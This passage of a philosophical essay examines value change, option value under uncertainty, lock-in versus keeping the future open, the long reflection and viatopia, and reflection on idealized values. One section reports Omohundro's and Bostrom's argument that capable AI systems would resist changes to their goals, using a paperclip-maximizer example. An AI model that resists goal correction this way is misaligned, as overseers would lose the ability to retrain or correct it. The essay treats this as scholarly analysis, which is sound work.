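She should accept a treatment only if *p* is below 1%. If *p* is 0.2% for A and 2% for B, A is worth 8 and B is worth −10, so she should take A. She can therefore rank the two changes by her fear of becoming cruel, though she could not rank them by her wish for growth. But she needs both probabilities to do this, and she has no evidence for them if the changes are wholly unforeseen. For risks this hard to specify, Blackford advises minimizing how bad the worst outcome could be, judged by current values.

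Limits can also exclude good changes. If people three hundred years ago had listed the changes they would find abhorrent, they would probably have included some of the sexual freedoms that Blackford welcomes. A longer list protects a person against more disasters but also rules out more of the growth she wanted. Anyone who takes her own openness seriously has reason to keep the list short, perhaps covering cruelty and the loss of her ability to reason. More cautious people could reasonably add to it.

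### Endorsing how a change happens

A person might also endorse a process of change without endorsing its result. A voter, for example, can accept an election as legitimate before she knows who will win, and still think afterward that the wrong candidate won. Similarly, a person might accept whatever values she comes to hold through a certain kind of process, before she knows what they will be.

This gives her a way to rank some unknown changes. She cannot compare the results of treatments A and B, but she can prefer A if it takes a year and she can stop halfway, while B works overnight. If the two treatments work in the same way, she still has no basis for choosing.

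One condition she can set on the process in advance is that the change should be gradual. Blackford wants people to approach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, regularly taking stock and deciding whether to continue. Chang suggests that a theory of rational choice could include a "wait and see" principle, under which people should postpone a transformative choice or divide it up, as Ullmann-Margalit advised.

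Small steps can go wrong even for someone who judges each one instead of drifting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether each step toward a transformation could be rational even though a single leap could not. Suppose a woman will accept any step that moves her values by no more than 1 unit from their current position, but would refuse a single leap of more than 5 units. After 20 one-unit steps in the same direction, her values will have moved 20 units, four times as far as she would have agreed to go at the outset. She accepts every step because she judges each one by the values she has at the time.

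To guard against this, she could write down what she cares about at the start, and why, and reread it at every stocktake. If she had to stay within 5 units of those original values, she could never change very much. A weaker condition would require her to be able to explain why she has moved away from them. That might be difficult if she has lost her feeling for what used to matter to her, but the written account would at least remind her that there is something to explain.

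She can also require that the change come about through her own judgment. Callard counts a change as a person's own work if the person makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons, so a change caused by a drug slipped into her coffee would not count. The person might add that she must be free to hear from people who disagree, and that nobody who would profit from her new values should control what she learns. The young fanatic's training would probably fail this test, even though he aspires to his new values as sincerely as the music student does to hers. This leaves open whether ordinary reflection would pass.

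Blackford adds the condition that enhancement should not undermine people's empathy for one another or the social bonds that depend on it. This limits the result more than the process. Without some such limit, a person would have to accept becoming cruel as long as she did so slowly, freely and after listening to everyone. Few people would agree to that in advance, so most can endorse a process only if some results are ruled out.

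Some transformative choices cannot meet all these conditions because, like having a child, they do not allow a trial.

If a person endorses a process that meets its conditions, she cannot reject the result merely because it differs from what she valued at the start. At a stocktake, she may stop because she has learned something troubling about the change or because it is approaching one of her limits. But if she stops whenever her values begin to change, she has endorsed only keeping the values she already had.

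The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument about prison sentences that helps show how far such a commitment goes. Lackey (2020) argues that judges should consider how much a prisoner may change, and that a life sentence without parole prevents anyone from taking later evidence of change into account. A judge who allows for parole commits the authorities to considering that evidence fairly, but does not promise that they will release the prisoner.

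Someone who endorses a process can keep living by her present values and arguing for them while it continues, just as a voter can campaign for one candidate in an election she considers fair. She does not have to believe that the result will be good, or adopt her future values in advance.

She does not have to begin the process, either. She may think that a change would be legitimate if it came about in a certain way and still have no reason to bring it about. Her reason would have to come from something else, such as a dim sense of a value she is missing or a wish not to stay as she is. Blackford's reason is dissatisfaction with the human body, which functions near its peak for only about two decades and then declines.

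## How unforeseeable change supports keeping the future open

Someone who endorses a process of change agrees to let it proceed before she knows where it will lead. Some philosophers want humanity to let its values change this way. One argument for doing so starts from the fact that nobody can foresee how those values would develop.

1. People's values may change in ways that nobody can now assess.
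2. If people lock in one set of values now, nobody will be able to act on any different values that people come to hold later.
3. If they wait instead, they can still settle on their present values later, or on different ones.
4. Waiting therefore has option value, and people should wait unless it would cost them more than the option is worth.

The argument for keeping options open can seem obvious, since a person with more options can still take the one she would have taken anyway. Economists and decision theorists have proved several results along these lines, but in most of them, people who wait gain information and keep the same values. These results support the argument only if changing one's values is enough like learning something.

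### Irreversible choices

Economists worked out this kind of option value in the 1970s, when they studied whether to build on wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result.

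*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in a simple form. A society decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land, and it cannot undo development. By the start of the second period, it has learned how much each use of the land is worth, but it can choose the better use only if it preserved the land in the first period.

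Suppose a forest is worth 160 if its plants turn out to have medical uses and 20 if they do not, and each is equally likely. Clearing the forest for farmland now is certain to be worth 100, but clearing it later would be worth only 90 because the farmers would miss the first harvests.

Clear it now: 100

Preserve it for good: (0.5 × 160) + (0.5 × 20) = 90

Wait, then choose: (0.5 × 160) + (0.5 × 90) = 125

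A planner who compared only the first two options would clear the forest. Waiting is better, because the society can keep the forest if the plants are useful and clear it if they are not. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines option value as the amount by which the value of waiting exceeds that of the better immediate commitment. In this case, the difference is 25.

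Fisher shows that the gain from learning can never be negative:

E[max(D, V)] ≥ max(E[D], E[V])

D is what the land is worth if the society waits and then develops it, V is what it is worth if the society waits and then preserves it, and E is expected value. The left side is the expected value of choosing after learning D and V, which is 125 in the example, and the right side is the expected value of choosing before learning them, which is 90.

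Waiting can still be worse than acting now. If the missed harvests were worth 70 instead of 10, waiting would be worth 95, and the society should clear the forest at once. It should also do so if it expects to learn nothing, because waiting would then be worth only 90. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

It can also be unclear which choice keeps more options open. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, a government that delays action avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that people who delay sometimes miss their best opportunity to act. Lock-in raises the same difficulty, since if a society postpones settling its values, a rival might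 settle them first.

Option value is also not always large. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth, such as how to count their benefits to the rest of the world. A similar question about how to value the outcomes is decisive for lock-in.

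### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result, that a rational person facing any decision does at least as well, in expectation, if she makes a free observation first. "Free" here means that the observation takes no money or time and causes no missed opportunities. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, and that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

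Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet on a horse called Red Rum, which wins the bettor $1 if the horse wins. Before deciding, she can listen to a tipster. Say she thinks that Red Rum has a 50% chance, so that the bet is worth nothing to her on average. She expects to raise this to 70% if the tip is good and lower it to 30% if the tip is bad, and she thinks that either tip is equally likely. If she listens, she will bet only after a good tip:

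0.5 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × −1) = 0.20

Listening is worth 20 cents to her. If she thought the tipster knew nothing, she could ignore the tip and lose nothing by having heard it.

Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even in simple cases. They describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is pointing only to within one place. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, or the same for a bet on odd. Before she looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so she should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, she learns from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes the losing bet look like the good one. She can work this out beforehand, so she should not look.

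The example relies on a disputed view of perception, according to which the person cannot use her knowledge of the setup to work out exactly where the hand is. But it illustrates that information is worth having only if a person can expect it to improve her decisions.

A more important limitation of Good's theorem for changes of value is that its proof assumes the person's values stay the same and only her beliefs change. The tip can change the bettor's opinion of Red Rum, but she still wants to win money. A woman who has a child to find out what parenthood is like may learn a great deal, but she may also come to want different things. If she does, Good's theorem does not show that her present self should expect to gain.

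### Flexibility and future tastes

Kreps's classic paper *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) considers someone who first chooses a set of options and later picks one item from it. She has a preference for flexibility if she always regards a set as at least as good as any smaller set it contains. She may also prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

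A diner reserving a table for next week might choose this way. One restaurant serves only fish, another serves only steak, and a third serves both. She thinks it equally likely that she will want fish, in which case fish will be worth 10 to her and steak 4, or that she will want steak, in which case the numbers are reversed. Either of the first two restaurants is worth 7 to her on average, and the third is worth 10. Her calculation is:

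value of a menu = Σₛ P(s) × (value of the best item on the menu by taste s)

Here, s is a taste she might have next week, and P(s) is the probability that she will have it. The calculation works like the forest one, except that she is uncertain about her own tastes instead of about medicinal plants.

A diner may want a longer menu even if she doesn't know what her future tastes might be, because she expects to be surprised. Nehring (1999) connects this preference for flexibility with contingencies that people anticipate but don't foresee in detail. This is close to the first premise of the argument for openness, that nobody can now assess how people's values will change.

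But Kreps's theorem describes people who already want flexibility, and does not show that everyone should want it. A man who is trying to stop drinking may book a table at a restaurant that serves no alcohol. He prefers the shorter menu because he expects to want wine when he gets there. He would reject the diner's formula, which counts each future taste as a reason to satisfy it. Parfit's young Russian nobleman similarly limited his future choices when he signed away his land in case he lost his ideals.

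Most people would let next week's appetite decide next week's dinner. It is less obvious that they should let future values decide the future.

### Two settlements

Suppose a society can adopt a permanent settlement, such as a constitution that nobody can ever amend. It can lock in settlement A now, or wait and choose later between A and settlement B. By its present values, A is worth 60 and B 20. There is a 50% chance that people's values will change, and by the new values A would be worth 30 and B 90. Waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 5 points, whatever happens.

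If people's values stay the same, the society will choose A after waiting. If they change, it will choose B. One way to assess the two plans is to judge each outcome by the values that people hold at the time:

Wait: (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 90) − 5 = 70

Lock in A: (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 30) = 45

Waiting is much better on this measure, because locking in A carries a 50% chance that people will have to live under a settlement they no longer want. But the society could also judge both plans by its present values, which rate B at only 20:

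Wait: (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 20) − 5 = 35

Lock in A: 60

Now locking in A is much better. By present values, waiting mostly creates a risk that people will change their minds and choose something worse.

A society could give some weight to each verdict, as Pettigrew does with a person's different selves. If the values people later hold get weight *w* and present values get 1 − *w*, waiting scores 35 + 35*w* and locking in A scores 60 − 15*w*, so waiting scores higher only if *w* is more than 0.5.

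| Weight on values held later | Wait | Lock in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 43.75 | 56.25 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.75 | 61.25 | 48.75 |
| 1 | 70 | 45 |

The penalty for waiting explains little of this disagreement. Without it, waiting would still score only 40 by present values, and later values would still need more than 40% of the weight for waiting to win. So the argument for waiting cannot rest on Good's theorem, by which any observation that carries no penalty is worth making. The penalty matters more if a change of values is unlikely. With only a 5% chance of change, waiting scores 56.5 by the values people will hold, compared with 58.5 for locking in A, so waiting would lose even if later values had all the weight.

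These calculations assume that people's values would be just as likely to change under a locked-in settlement. A more thorough settlement might prevent such change, for example by controlling what children learn. Nobody would then come to dislike A, so it would be worth 60 by both present and later values. Waiting would score higher only if later values had more than about 71% of the weight. Disturbingly, a settlement scores better the more completely it controls what people want. The woman who could train herself to approve of an oppressive society raised the same problem for Pettigrew. Anyone who objects to such control needs to count it as a harm in itself, because a sum of people's satisfaction leaves it out.

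The example also assumes that a point on the old scale is worth the same as a point on the new one, which is as hard to establish for a society as for one person.

This would be simpler if waiting only gave people information. For example, people's values might stay the same, but with a 50% chance of discovering that B would cure many diseases and A would cause a famine. After that discovery, people would rate B at 90 and A at 30 by the values they hold today. Waiting would score 70 and locking in A would score 45, with no rival calculation. The argument for openness is therefore strong when later values reflect something people don't yet know but already have reason to care about. Otherwise, the argument needs some other reason to give later values authority.

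### Why later values might deserve authority

A moral realist can see a change of values as a discovery, because people who come to prefer B may have found out that B really is better. She can interpret the weight *w* as the probability that the new values are correct if they turn out to differ from the old ones. In the example, she should wait if she puts this probability above 50%.

She needs some basis for putting it that high. The bettor listens to the tipster because she thinks his tips are related to which horse wins. Similarly, a realist has to think the way people's values change is related to moral truth. If values drift with fashion, she has no reason to think so. Reflection is more promising, because people who reflect look for inconsistencies, learn relevant facts and listen to those a policy would hurt. But she cannot check whether reflection works by comparing its results with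 the moral truth.

Realism can also count against waiting. A believer who is certain that her scripture contains the whole moral truth will expect any departure from it to be a mistake, so she has reason to lock in her present values if she can. Realism supports openness when it is combined with doubt about one's present values and some trust in the process that would change them.

An anti-realist cannot appeal to such a discovery. The most direct reason she can give is a meta-preference. If people now want their values to grow, they have a present reason to let later values decide some things. But their wish for growth has to be strong. Suppose that present values add *g* points to B if people come to choose it through the kind of growth they want. Judged by present values, waiting is now worth:

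(0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × (20 + *g*)) − 5 = 35 + 0.5*g*

This is more than 60 only if *g* is above 50. People would have to value growing more than the 40-point difference between A and B plus the loss from waiting.

The requirement is easier to meet if they value having a real chance to reconsider, even if they keep their present values. They then gain the extra points whatever happens, so they need only 25. A couple may feel this way about marriage, and be glad that they stay together by choice even though neither ever wants to leave. Either way, as with the treatments that might make someone cruel, no plausible bonus would make up for a future that people find monstrous.

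Some anti-realists can argue more like realists. Someone who cares about her idealized values can treat *w* as the chance that the new values are closer to those ideals than her present ones. This makes the change more like learning, but only if she can say which conditions would make later reflection trustworthy.

If the realist is right that reflection tends toward the truth, everyone has a reason to keep the future open, including people who dislike change. The anti-realist's reason applies only to people who want their values to grow or who care about what they would think after reflection. On the anti-realist view, someone who cares above all about preserving her community's traditions would not be making a mistake if she preferred to lock them in. But the anti-realist only has to know what people want, which is easier to investigate than whether reflection leads to moral truth.

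### The long reflection and viatopia

The best-known proposal for keeping the future open in this way is the "long reflection", which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. They imagine a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes the time to work out what a good society would be. In the terms of the example, humanity would choose to wait and use the time to examine its values.

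MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines this as a halfway stage from which a society is on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. A few months earlier, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he associated viatopia with a low risk of extinction, a variety of moral perspectives and careful collective decisions.

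People can often recognize a good intermediate position without knowing where they want to end up. MacAskill compares viatopia to the high ground that lost travelers climb to survey the land, and to a teenager's education, which is useful even if she doesn't know what she wants to do with her life.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians describe an ideal society and try to build it, but earlier generations' ideals often look terrible to their descendants. "Protopians", a term from the writer Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this will not be enough if companies succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. People would face many huge problems at once, and would need some idea of where they were heading to decide which to solve first. They might have to choose between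 developing AI quickly to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser and safer. Waiting could do great harm, since people would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured.

MacAskill's provisional list of what viatopia might contain begins with things that would help a society whatever its goals, such as material wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. He takes this idea from John Rawls, who described "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. The list also includes conditions that would help a society steer itself well. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and collective debates should let better arguments win over time.

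The argument depends more on the conditions about reflection and debate than on the one about keeping many futures possible. A society could keep every future available and still have its values changed by propaganda, and nobody would have reason to defer to the result. If people change their minds because they have heard better arguments, a realist has some reason to think their new values are closer to the truth, and an anti-realist may recognize the change as the kind of growth she wanted.

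MacAskill takes some of this authority for granted in his case against utopias. He expects that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to "our more-enlightened descendants". If they are more enlightened, people today should hesitate to bind them. But their disapproval alone would not show that they are, because people who had become crueler would also disapprove of a kind society. Blackford's historical examples of changed values did not show it either.

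Viatopia also requires some permanence. MacAskill includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its institutions, since a society that let anyone seize power would not stay open for long. These protections are less restrictive than a final settlement because they leave people free to argue for almost any way of life, but they are not neutral. Someone who believes that open debate corrupts people would see permanent protection for debate as locking in their opponents' values. Supporters of viatopia have to defend these protections by their present values, as they would any other settlement.

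### Prison sentences that nobody can review

Jennifer Lackey applies similar reasoning to life sentences, which courts already impose. In *The Irrationality of Natural Life Sentences* (2016), she describes teaching philosophy at a maximum-security prison near Chicago. Nearly all her students were serving "natural life" sentences, which offer no possibility of parole. One had been in prison since he was fourteen.

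Lackey (2018) argues in *Punishment and Transformation* that whoever punishes someone should take account of the relevant evidence available at the time, including the prisoner's state of mind after the crime. People can change radically, especially over decades. A long sentence that nobody can revise rules out in advance any consideration of such changes, so Lackey concludes that it is irrational as a response to evidence.

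Lackey points out that courts already consider what offenders think long after a crime. In 2014, prosecutors offered a psychology professor a six-year sentence for her part in a 1995 killing, and cited her later acceptance of her role in it. Judges often treat two offenders differently because only one of them is remorseful. Lackey asks why they should not also treat one person differently at 19 and at 49, if that person's attitude to the crime has changed as much as the two offenders' attitudes differ.

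Lackey extends the argument to the people who punish, who can also change. President Bill Clinton signed a 1994 law that contributed to longer sentences, and later said it had made the problem worse. Jeanne Bishop had been ready to write off the killer of her pregnant sister and brother-in-law, but came to forgive him. A judge who imposes a life sentence therefore cannot foresee who the prisoner will become, or how people will later think about punishment. Lackey compares these unknowns with Paul's two problems, unknown value and changing preferences, except that the judge is deciding about someone else's life.

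Lackey does not think such ignorance makes every choice irrational, since someone can reasonably taste durian without knowing what it is like. But a life sentence takes away another person's freedom for decades, and a court can avoid the problem by leaving the sentence open to review. Lackey describes Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years, which the authorities can extend by five years at a time if they still think the prisoner is dangerous. She accepts that a review could count against a prisoner as well as for him, though she thinks there may be good moral reasons to limit how long any sentence can become.

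One half of her argument is stronger than the other. A prisoner's transformation can be information in Fisher and Good's sense. If a judge thinks punishment should depend partly on remorse and danger, she will want a later board to know whether the prisoner is remorseful and safe, so she has a reason, by her own standards, to allow a review.

A change in the punishers' attitudes is more like the change from A to B. A judge who believes that murderers deserve to die in prison can foresee that a more forgiving society might release them. By her present standards, releasing them would be a mistake, and a review would allow it. Lackey asks whose preferences should count, and advises people not to bind their future selves when they can avoid it. But leaving the decision open favors the later preferences, because the people who hold them will make the decision.

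Lackey's best answer to this judge is that people have good reason to doubt their views about punishment. Some countries once tortured criminals to death in public, and some now fine people for crimes that others punish by cutting off a hand. She adds that attitudes have not simply become more lenient, since American sentences grew much longer in recent decades. This variety should make a realist less confident that her own society has found the right punishments. It has less force for an anti-realist who is content with her present standards, though it may persuade one who wants her standards to survive comparison with others.

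Lackey also considers a pill that instantly changes a person's preferences. A remorseless man might plan a violent crime, commit it, and then take the pill to get a shorter sentence. She tentatively suggests that his new remorse might count for less because of how he acquired it. A society's later values could also count for less because of how the society acquired them. People today would have little reason to give those values half the weight in deciding between A and B if the society's rulers had engineered them, but more reason if the society had reached them by considering arguments and evidence.

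## The objection that reflection itself changes people unpredictably

Considering arguments and evidence can itself change people, and nobody who starts a long period of reflection can tell what sort of person they will be at the end. This is a problem for the argument for openness, which assumes that reflection makes later values worth waiting for.

### How reflection becomes a transformative choice

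The reflection that supporters of openness have in mind could go much further than an afternoon spent thinking about the ethics of eating meat, which will not transform most people. In what Gloor calls his favorite thinking environment, a person lives somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, with unlimited time and a superintelligent AI adviser. She can run experiments in virtual reality on copies of herself. One copy might live as someone of another gender or social class, while another might have new emotions or enhanced reasoning. The copies report what they have learned, and she can let one of them choose her values.

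This kind of reflection fits the definition of a transformative choice. A copy who feels a new emotion learns something nobody could have told her, and may come to care about different things as a result. The person who set up the experiment cannot assess those changes beforehand.

Even the less exotic parts of the environment could change someone. Gloor points out that the outside world is on pause, so there is no poverty to relieve and no factory farm to close. A woman who has devoted her life to such causes because they felt urgent may stop feeling that urgency and come to care more about designing a utopia. Years alone could make her lonely, but any companions she invites will influence her too. The order in which she hears arguments may also matter, because she could become attached to the principles she accepts first.

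Carlsmith gives a simpler example. Suppose a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel, but she would call it insight afterwards. She cannot settle which it is by checking the novel's facts and logic, because it contains no falsehoods or logical errors.

An opponent of openness can use these examples to argue as follows.

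1. Supporters of openness ask people to trust later values because those values will come from reflection.
2. Thorough reflection would include experiences, and perhaps alterations to people's minds, that change what they care about in ways they cannot foresee.
3. People who choose such reflection therefore cannot assess where it will lead. Their later approval would be weak evidence that it had led somewhere good, because the same process would have produced the approval.
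4. So the mere fact that values came from reflection gives people today little reason to defer to them.

The objection relies on the supporters' own premise. They oppose lock-in because nobody can assess how people's values might develop, but letting those values develop is a gamble for the same reason.

The gamble may get worse as reflection goes on. Suppose it proceeds in 100 stages, and each stage has a 1% chance of leading people away from what they care about without their noticing. The chance that they get through every stage safely is:

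0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody corrects an earlier mistake. A moral realist may doubt that assumption, because she thinks good arguments tend to bring people back toward the truth. An anti-realist first has to say what would count as a mistake. She will often appeal to her idealized values, but Carlsmith thinks these cannot do everything she wants from them.

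### Carlsmith on idealized values

Carlsmith examines the view that a person's idealized values, such as those she would hold if she knew all the relevant facts, determine what is valuable for her. In one of his cases, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the "puppy" is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. Carlsmith has long been sympathetic to the view, but he thinks its defenders often treat idealized values much as realists treat moral truth, as a standard that already exists and can be discovered.

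To test this, he imagines a version of himself that knows everything and has a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of puppies playing in the grass, whose appeal he can see for himself. Galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith does not know whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien.

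The question of what Carlsmith would value if he knew everything may have no single answer, a problem called indeterminacy. There may be many ways to turn him into a being who knows everything, and the results may value different things, depending for example on what each one learned first. Knowing all the facts would not settle how they should balance an elegant principle against a strong intuition. If Carlsmith's idealized values are indeterminate, there is no definite set of values for him to compare with galaxy Joe's.

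His reasoning becomes circular when he tries to say which of these beings went through the right procedure. He cannot pick the procedure that leads to the moral truth, because on this view there is no moral truth apart from what the right procedure produces. He could pick the procedure that he would choose after idealization, but then he needs to know which idealization to use. It is also not enough that the people who come out of a procedure approve of it, because brainwashing that made a man care only about paperclips could also convince him that he now understood what matters.

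Carlsmith could avoid the circularity by using the procedure he favors now. But his present views about procedures may conflict, and he would be treating them as beyond criticism while using them to judge everything else. He could add further checks, such as having ten copies of himself think about each step for a thousand years, but he would then wonder why not a hundred copies or a billion years.

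The third problem, passivity, arises once a person reaches the idealized state. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and one day she has it. Her rule is now to do whatever she would do, which gives her no guidance, so she has to decide for herself what to care about. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such choices. He thinks they can make some of these choices now instead of leaving them all to a better-informed self.

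Circularity and passivity are mainly problems for an anti-realist, because a realist has a standard outside the procedure. Indeterminacy may be milder in practice than in theory. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might lead to similar values, and that even versions of him that disagree about a lot could agree on some things. None of the plausible versions would want to torture cats or devote their resources to eating bricks. He can therefore treat either as a mistake, even if nothing determines which of the remaining futures would be best.

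### Gloor on values that reflection leaves open

Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if no unique set of values follows from everything there is to know about her beliefs and psychology. He compares morality with athletic fitness. Someone who wants to become as fit as possible may find that the ideal body for a marathon differs from the ideal body for a sprint. More research into the meaning of "fitness" will not tell her which to aim for. Gloor thinks doing good impartially is similar, because careful people can work out what it means in several defensible ways. They differ, for example, on population ethics, which concerns how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

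Reflection may not remove this indecision. Gloor describes strategies that range from conservative, where people protect the convictions they already have, to open-minded, where they learn as much as they can before forming any. Even an open-minded person must eventually start forming convictions, or her reflection will never produce a result. She could wait until she saw the right answer if moral realism were true, but if it is false, she may understand every option perfectly and still find that none stands out. Which view she then chooses might depend on small details of the procedure.

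Gloor thinks under-defined values are a problem if a person would have reflected differently had she known what was happening. For example, she might have avoided forming convictions only because she wrongly believed there was a moral truth to discover. But someone may understand her options and be content to leave some questions open, and Gloor does not consider that a problem.

The consequences are more serious if the result becomes permanent. Gloor's thinking environment is meant to keep people from locking in their values too early, but a person in it eventually has to give the AI adviser a precise specification of her values, which could lock in an accidental change. He warns that she might settle on one impulsively, just to be done, after too long in a strange place with too many options. She might also start a simulation to learn about different pleasures and stay there for centuries,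 forgetting most of her other ideals. Outsiders might tamper with the environment to influence her, and the adviser might nudge her toward values it had misidentified as hers.

Gloor thinks people can reasonably trust some of their present moral convictions more than they trust the procedure, because even setting it up takes so many judgment calls. Wei Dai, who has also written about how reflection could go wrong, challenges this in an exchange below *Reminder*, an online post about why morality is still unsolved. Dai asks why anyone should now lock in assumptions about how to reason, when people may later have tools that show them what they would conclude from each set of assumptions after a century of thought. Dai also asks why people today should not wait another thousand years, since hardly anyone would advise people of a thousand years ago to lock in their assumptions.

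Gloor replies that a far more intelligent Dai might see many more considerations and find them just as disorienting. Waiting also has drawbacks. Gloor says he would have put less effort into ethics, and had fewer useful ideas, if he had not been convinced that he wanted to reduce suffering.

This is a good reason for Gloor to act on his convictions, but not for him or anyone else to make them permanent. A scientist can devote her career to one theory without wanting to stop others from testing it. Dai's question is harder to answer when the commitment would bind everyone forever, because people who found a better way to reason could no longer use it.

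### Keeping the values one has

If nobody can guarantee where reflection will lead, people might prefer to act on their present values. Agar, the critic of radical enhancement whom Blackford answers, argues for doing so. He accepts some moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to present limits. A review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives examples of radical enhancement, such as running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years.

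Agar illustrates the danger with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but acquire the aliens' values. They urge everyone else to join them because they find life much better without love, ambition or fear. Their enthusiasm is no better a guide to whether to join them than that of the vampires in Paul's example.

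Agar agrees that radical enhancement could have great benefits, such as faster cures for diseases, but he worries that people would lose activities they value for their own sake. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that capacity in a brain implant could compete with the computer, but would miss the experience of developing a talent over many years. Enhanced players might not regret this, but Agar thinks people should still decide by the values they have now.

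The reviewer wonders whether Agar is in the same position as Romans who feared the early Christians, or white southerners who feared racial integration. They too thought change threatened their most basic values. Like Blackford's historical examples, the comparison is a reason to doubt one's present values, but it does not show that Agar is wrong about chess implants.

A milder position would avoid some of this difficulty. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies describes "evaluative conservatism", the view that people should have some preference for the values in their current way of life, even if enhancement promises significant goods. A large enough improvement could still outweigh that preference. Agar's own argument also applies only to people who would reflect with radically altered minds, not to people who would reflect by reading, arguing and living among strangers.

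Writers on AI have developed a more general argument for keeping one's goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that most highly capable systems would have a reason to keep theirs. For example, a machine that always does whatever it predicts will produce the most paperclips would try to prevent a change to its goal, because it would predict fewer paperclips after the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including keeping their final goals intact, because these help with almost anything. A summary of his argument by IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, treats goal preservation as more important than self-preservation for understanding a superintelligent AI.

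A society reasons like the paperclip machine if it locks in its preferred settlement because its present values favor doing so. But even Bostrom allows that an agent can sometimes have reason to change its goals. It may have meta-preferences, such as a person's wish to become more generous. It may also serve its present goals better by changing them to win others' trust. An agent facing blackmail might protect itself by coming to hate giving in so much that threats no longer worked, provided the blackmailers knew this.

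Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep her goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that an agent who abandons a goal becomes less likely to achieve it. But they argue that at no time is she irrational in this way, because once she has abandoned the goal it is no longer hers, and she is not failing to take the means to any goal she has. If they are right, people can let their values change without making a mistake in reasoning, but the argument gives them no reason to do so. It also would not stop Omohundro's machine from resisting such a change, because the machine ranks every action by the number of paperclips it expects.

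The argument from goal preservation has a bigger weakness when applied to people, who often have no clear goal to preserve. Carlsmith contrasts humans with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its goals. Humans instead have a tangle of desires, habits and principles. Suppose a man believes that he must not let a child drown to save his expensive suit. He also believes that he may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. These three beliefs are inconsistent. To lock in his present values, he must first work out which belief to give up, and that takes reflection.

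### Holm's dilemma

The bioethicist Søren Holm has posed a dilemma for people who recommend a radically changed future. The future is either opaque or transparent to people now. If it is opaque, they cannot see what would be good about it, so it gives them no reason to pursue it. If it is transparent, they can assess it as they would anything else. Galaxy Joe's world of mirrors is opaque to Carlsmith, so nothing about the mirrors gives him a reason to build them. If galaxy Joe could explain their appeal, Carlsmith could weigh it against the appeal of puppies.

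This is a powerful objection to the argument that humanity should transform itself because the result would be wonderful beyond human understanding. People could make the same argument for any incomprehensible future, including a terrible one.

Openness requires less, because people can keep an option available before they have any reason to take it. Someone who inherits a locked chest can have a reason not to burn it without believing that it contains treasure, but only if she thinks that it might and that she may one day be able to open it and recognize what is inside. If people could know nothing about a changed future, they would have no more reason to expect it to be good than to expect it to be bad. Supporters of openness therefore have to claim some partial knowledge, such as that people who reflect carefully tend to notice suffering they had overlooked.

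Many changes fall between Holm's two extremes. Callard's music student understood a little of what she hoped to love. Similarly, people might know that a proposed alteration makes its recipients kinder and more patient, but not what the recipients find so absorbing about their new lives. People considering the alteration can count the kindness in its favor and give no weight to what they do not understand.

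A person can fully understand a change of values and remain torn about it, even when the change has no appeal of mystery, as in Holm's dilemma. The woman who knew exactly how parenthood would change her values still had to decide whether her present or her later values should count for more.

### What refusing to reflect would fix in place

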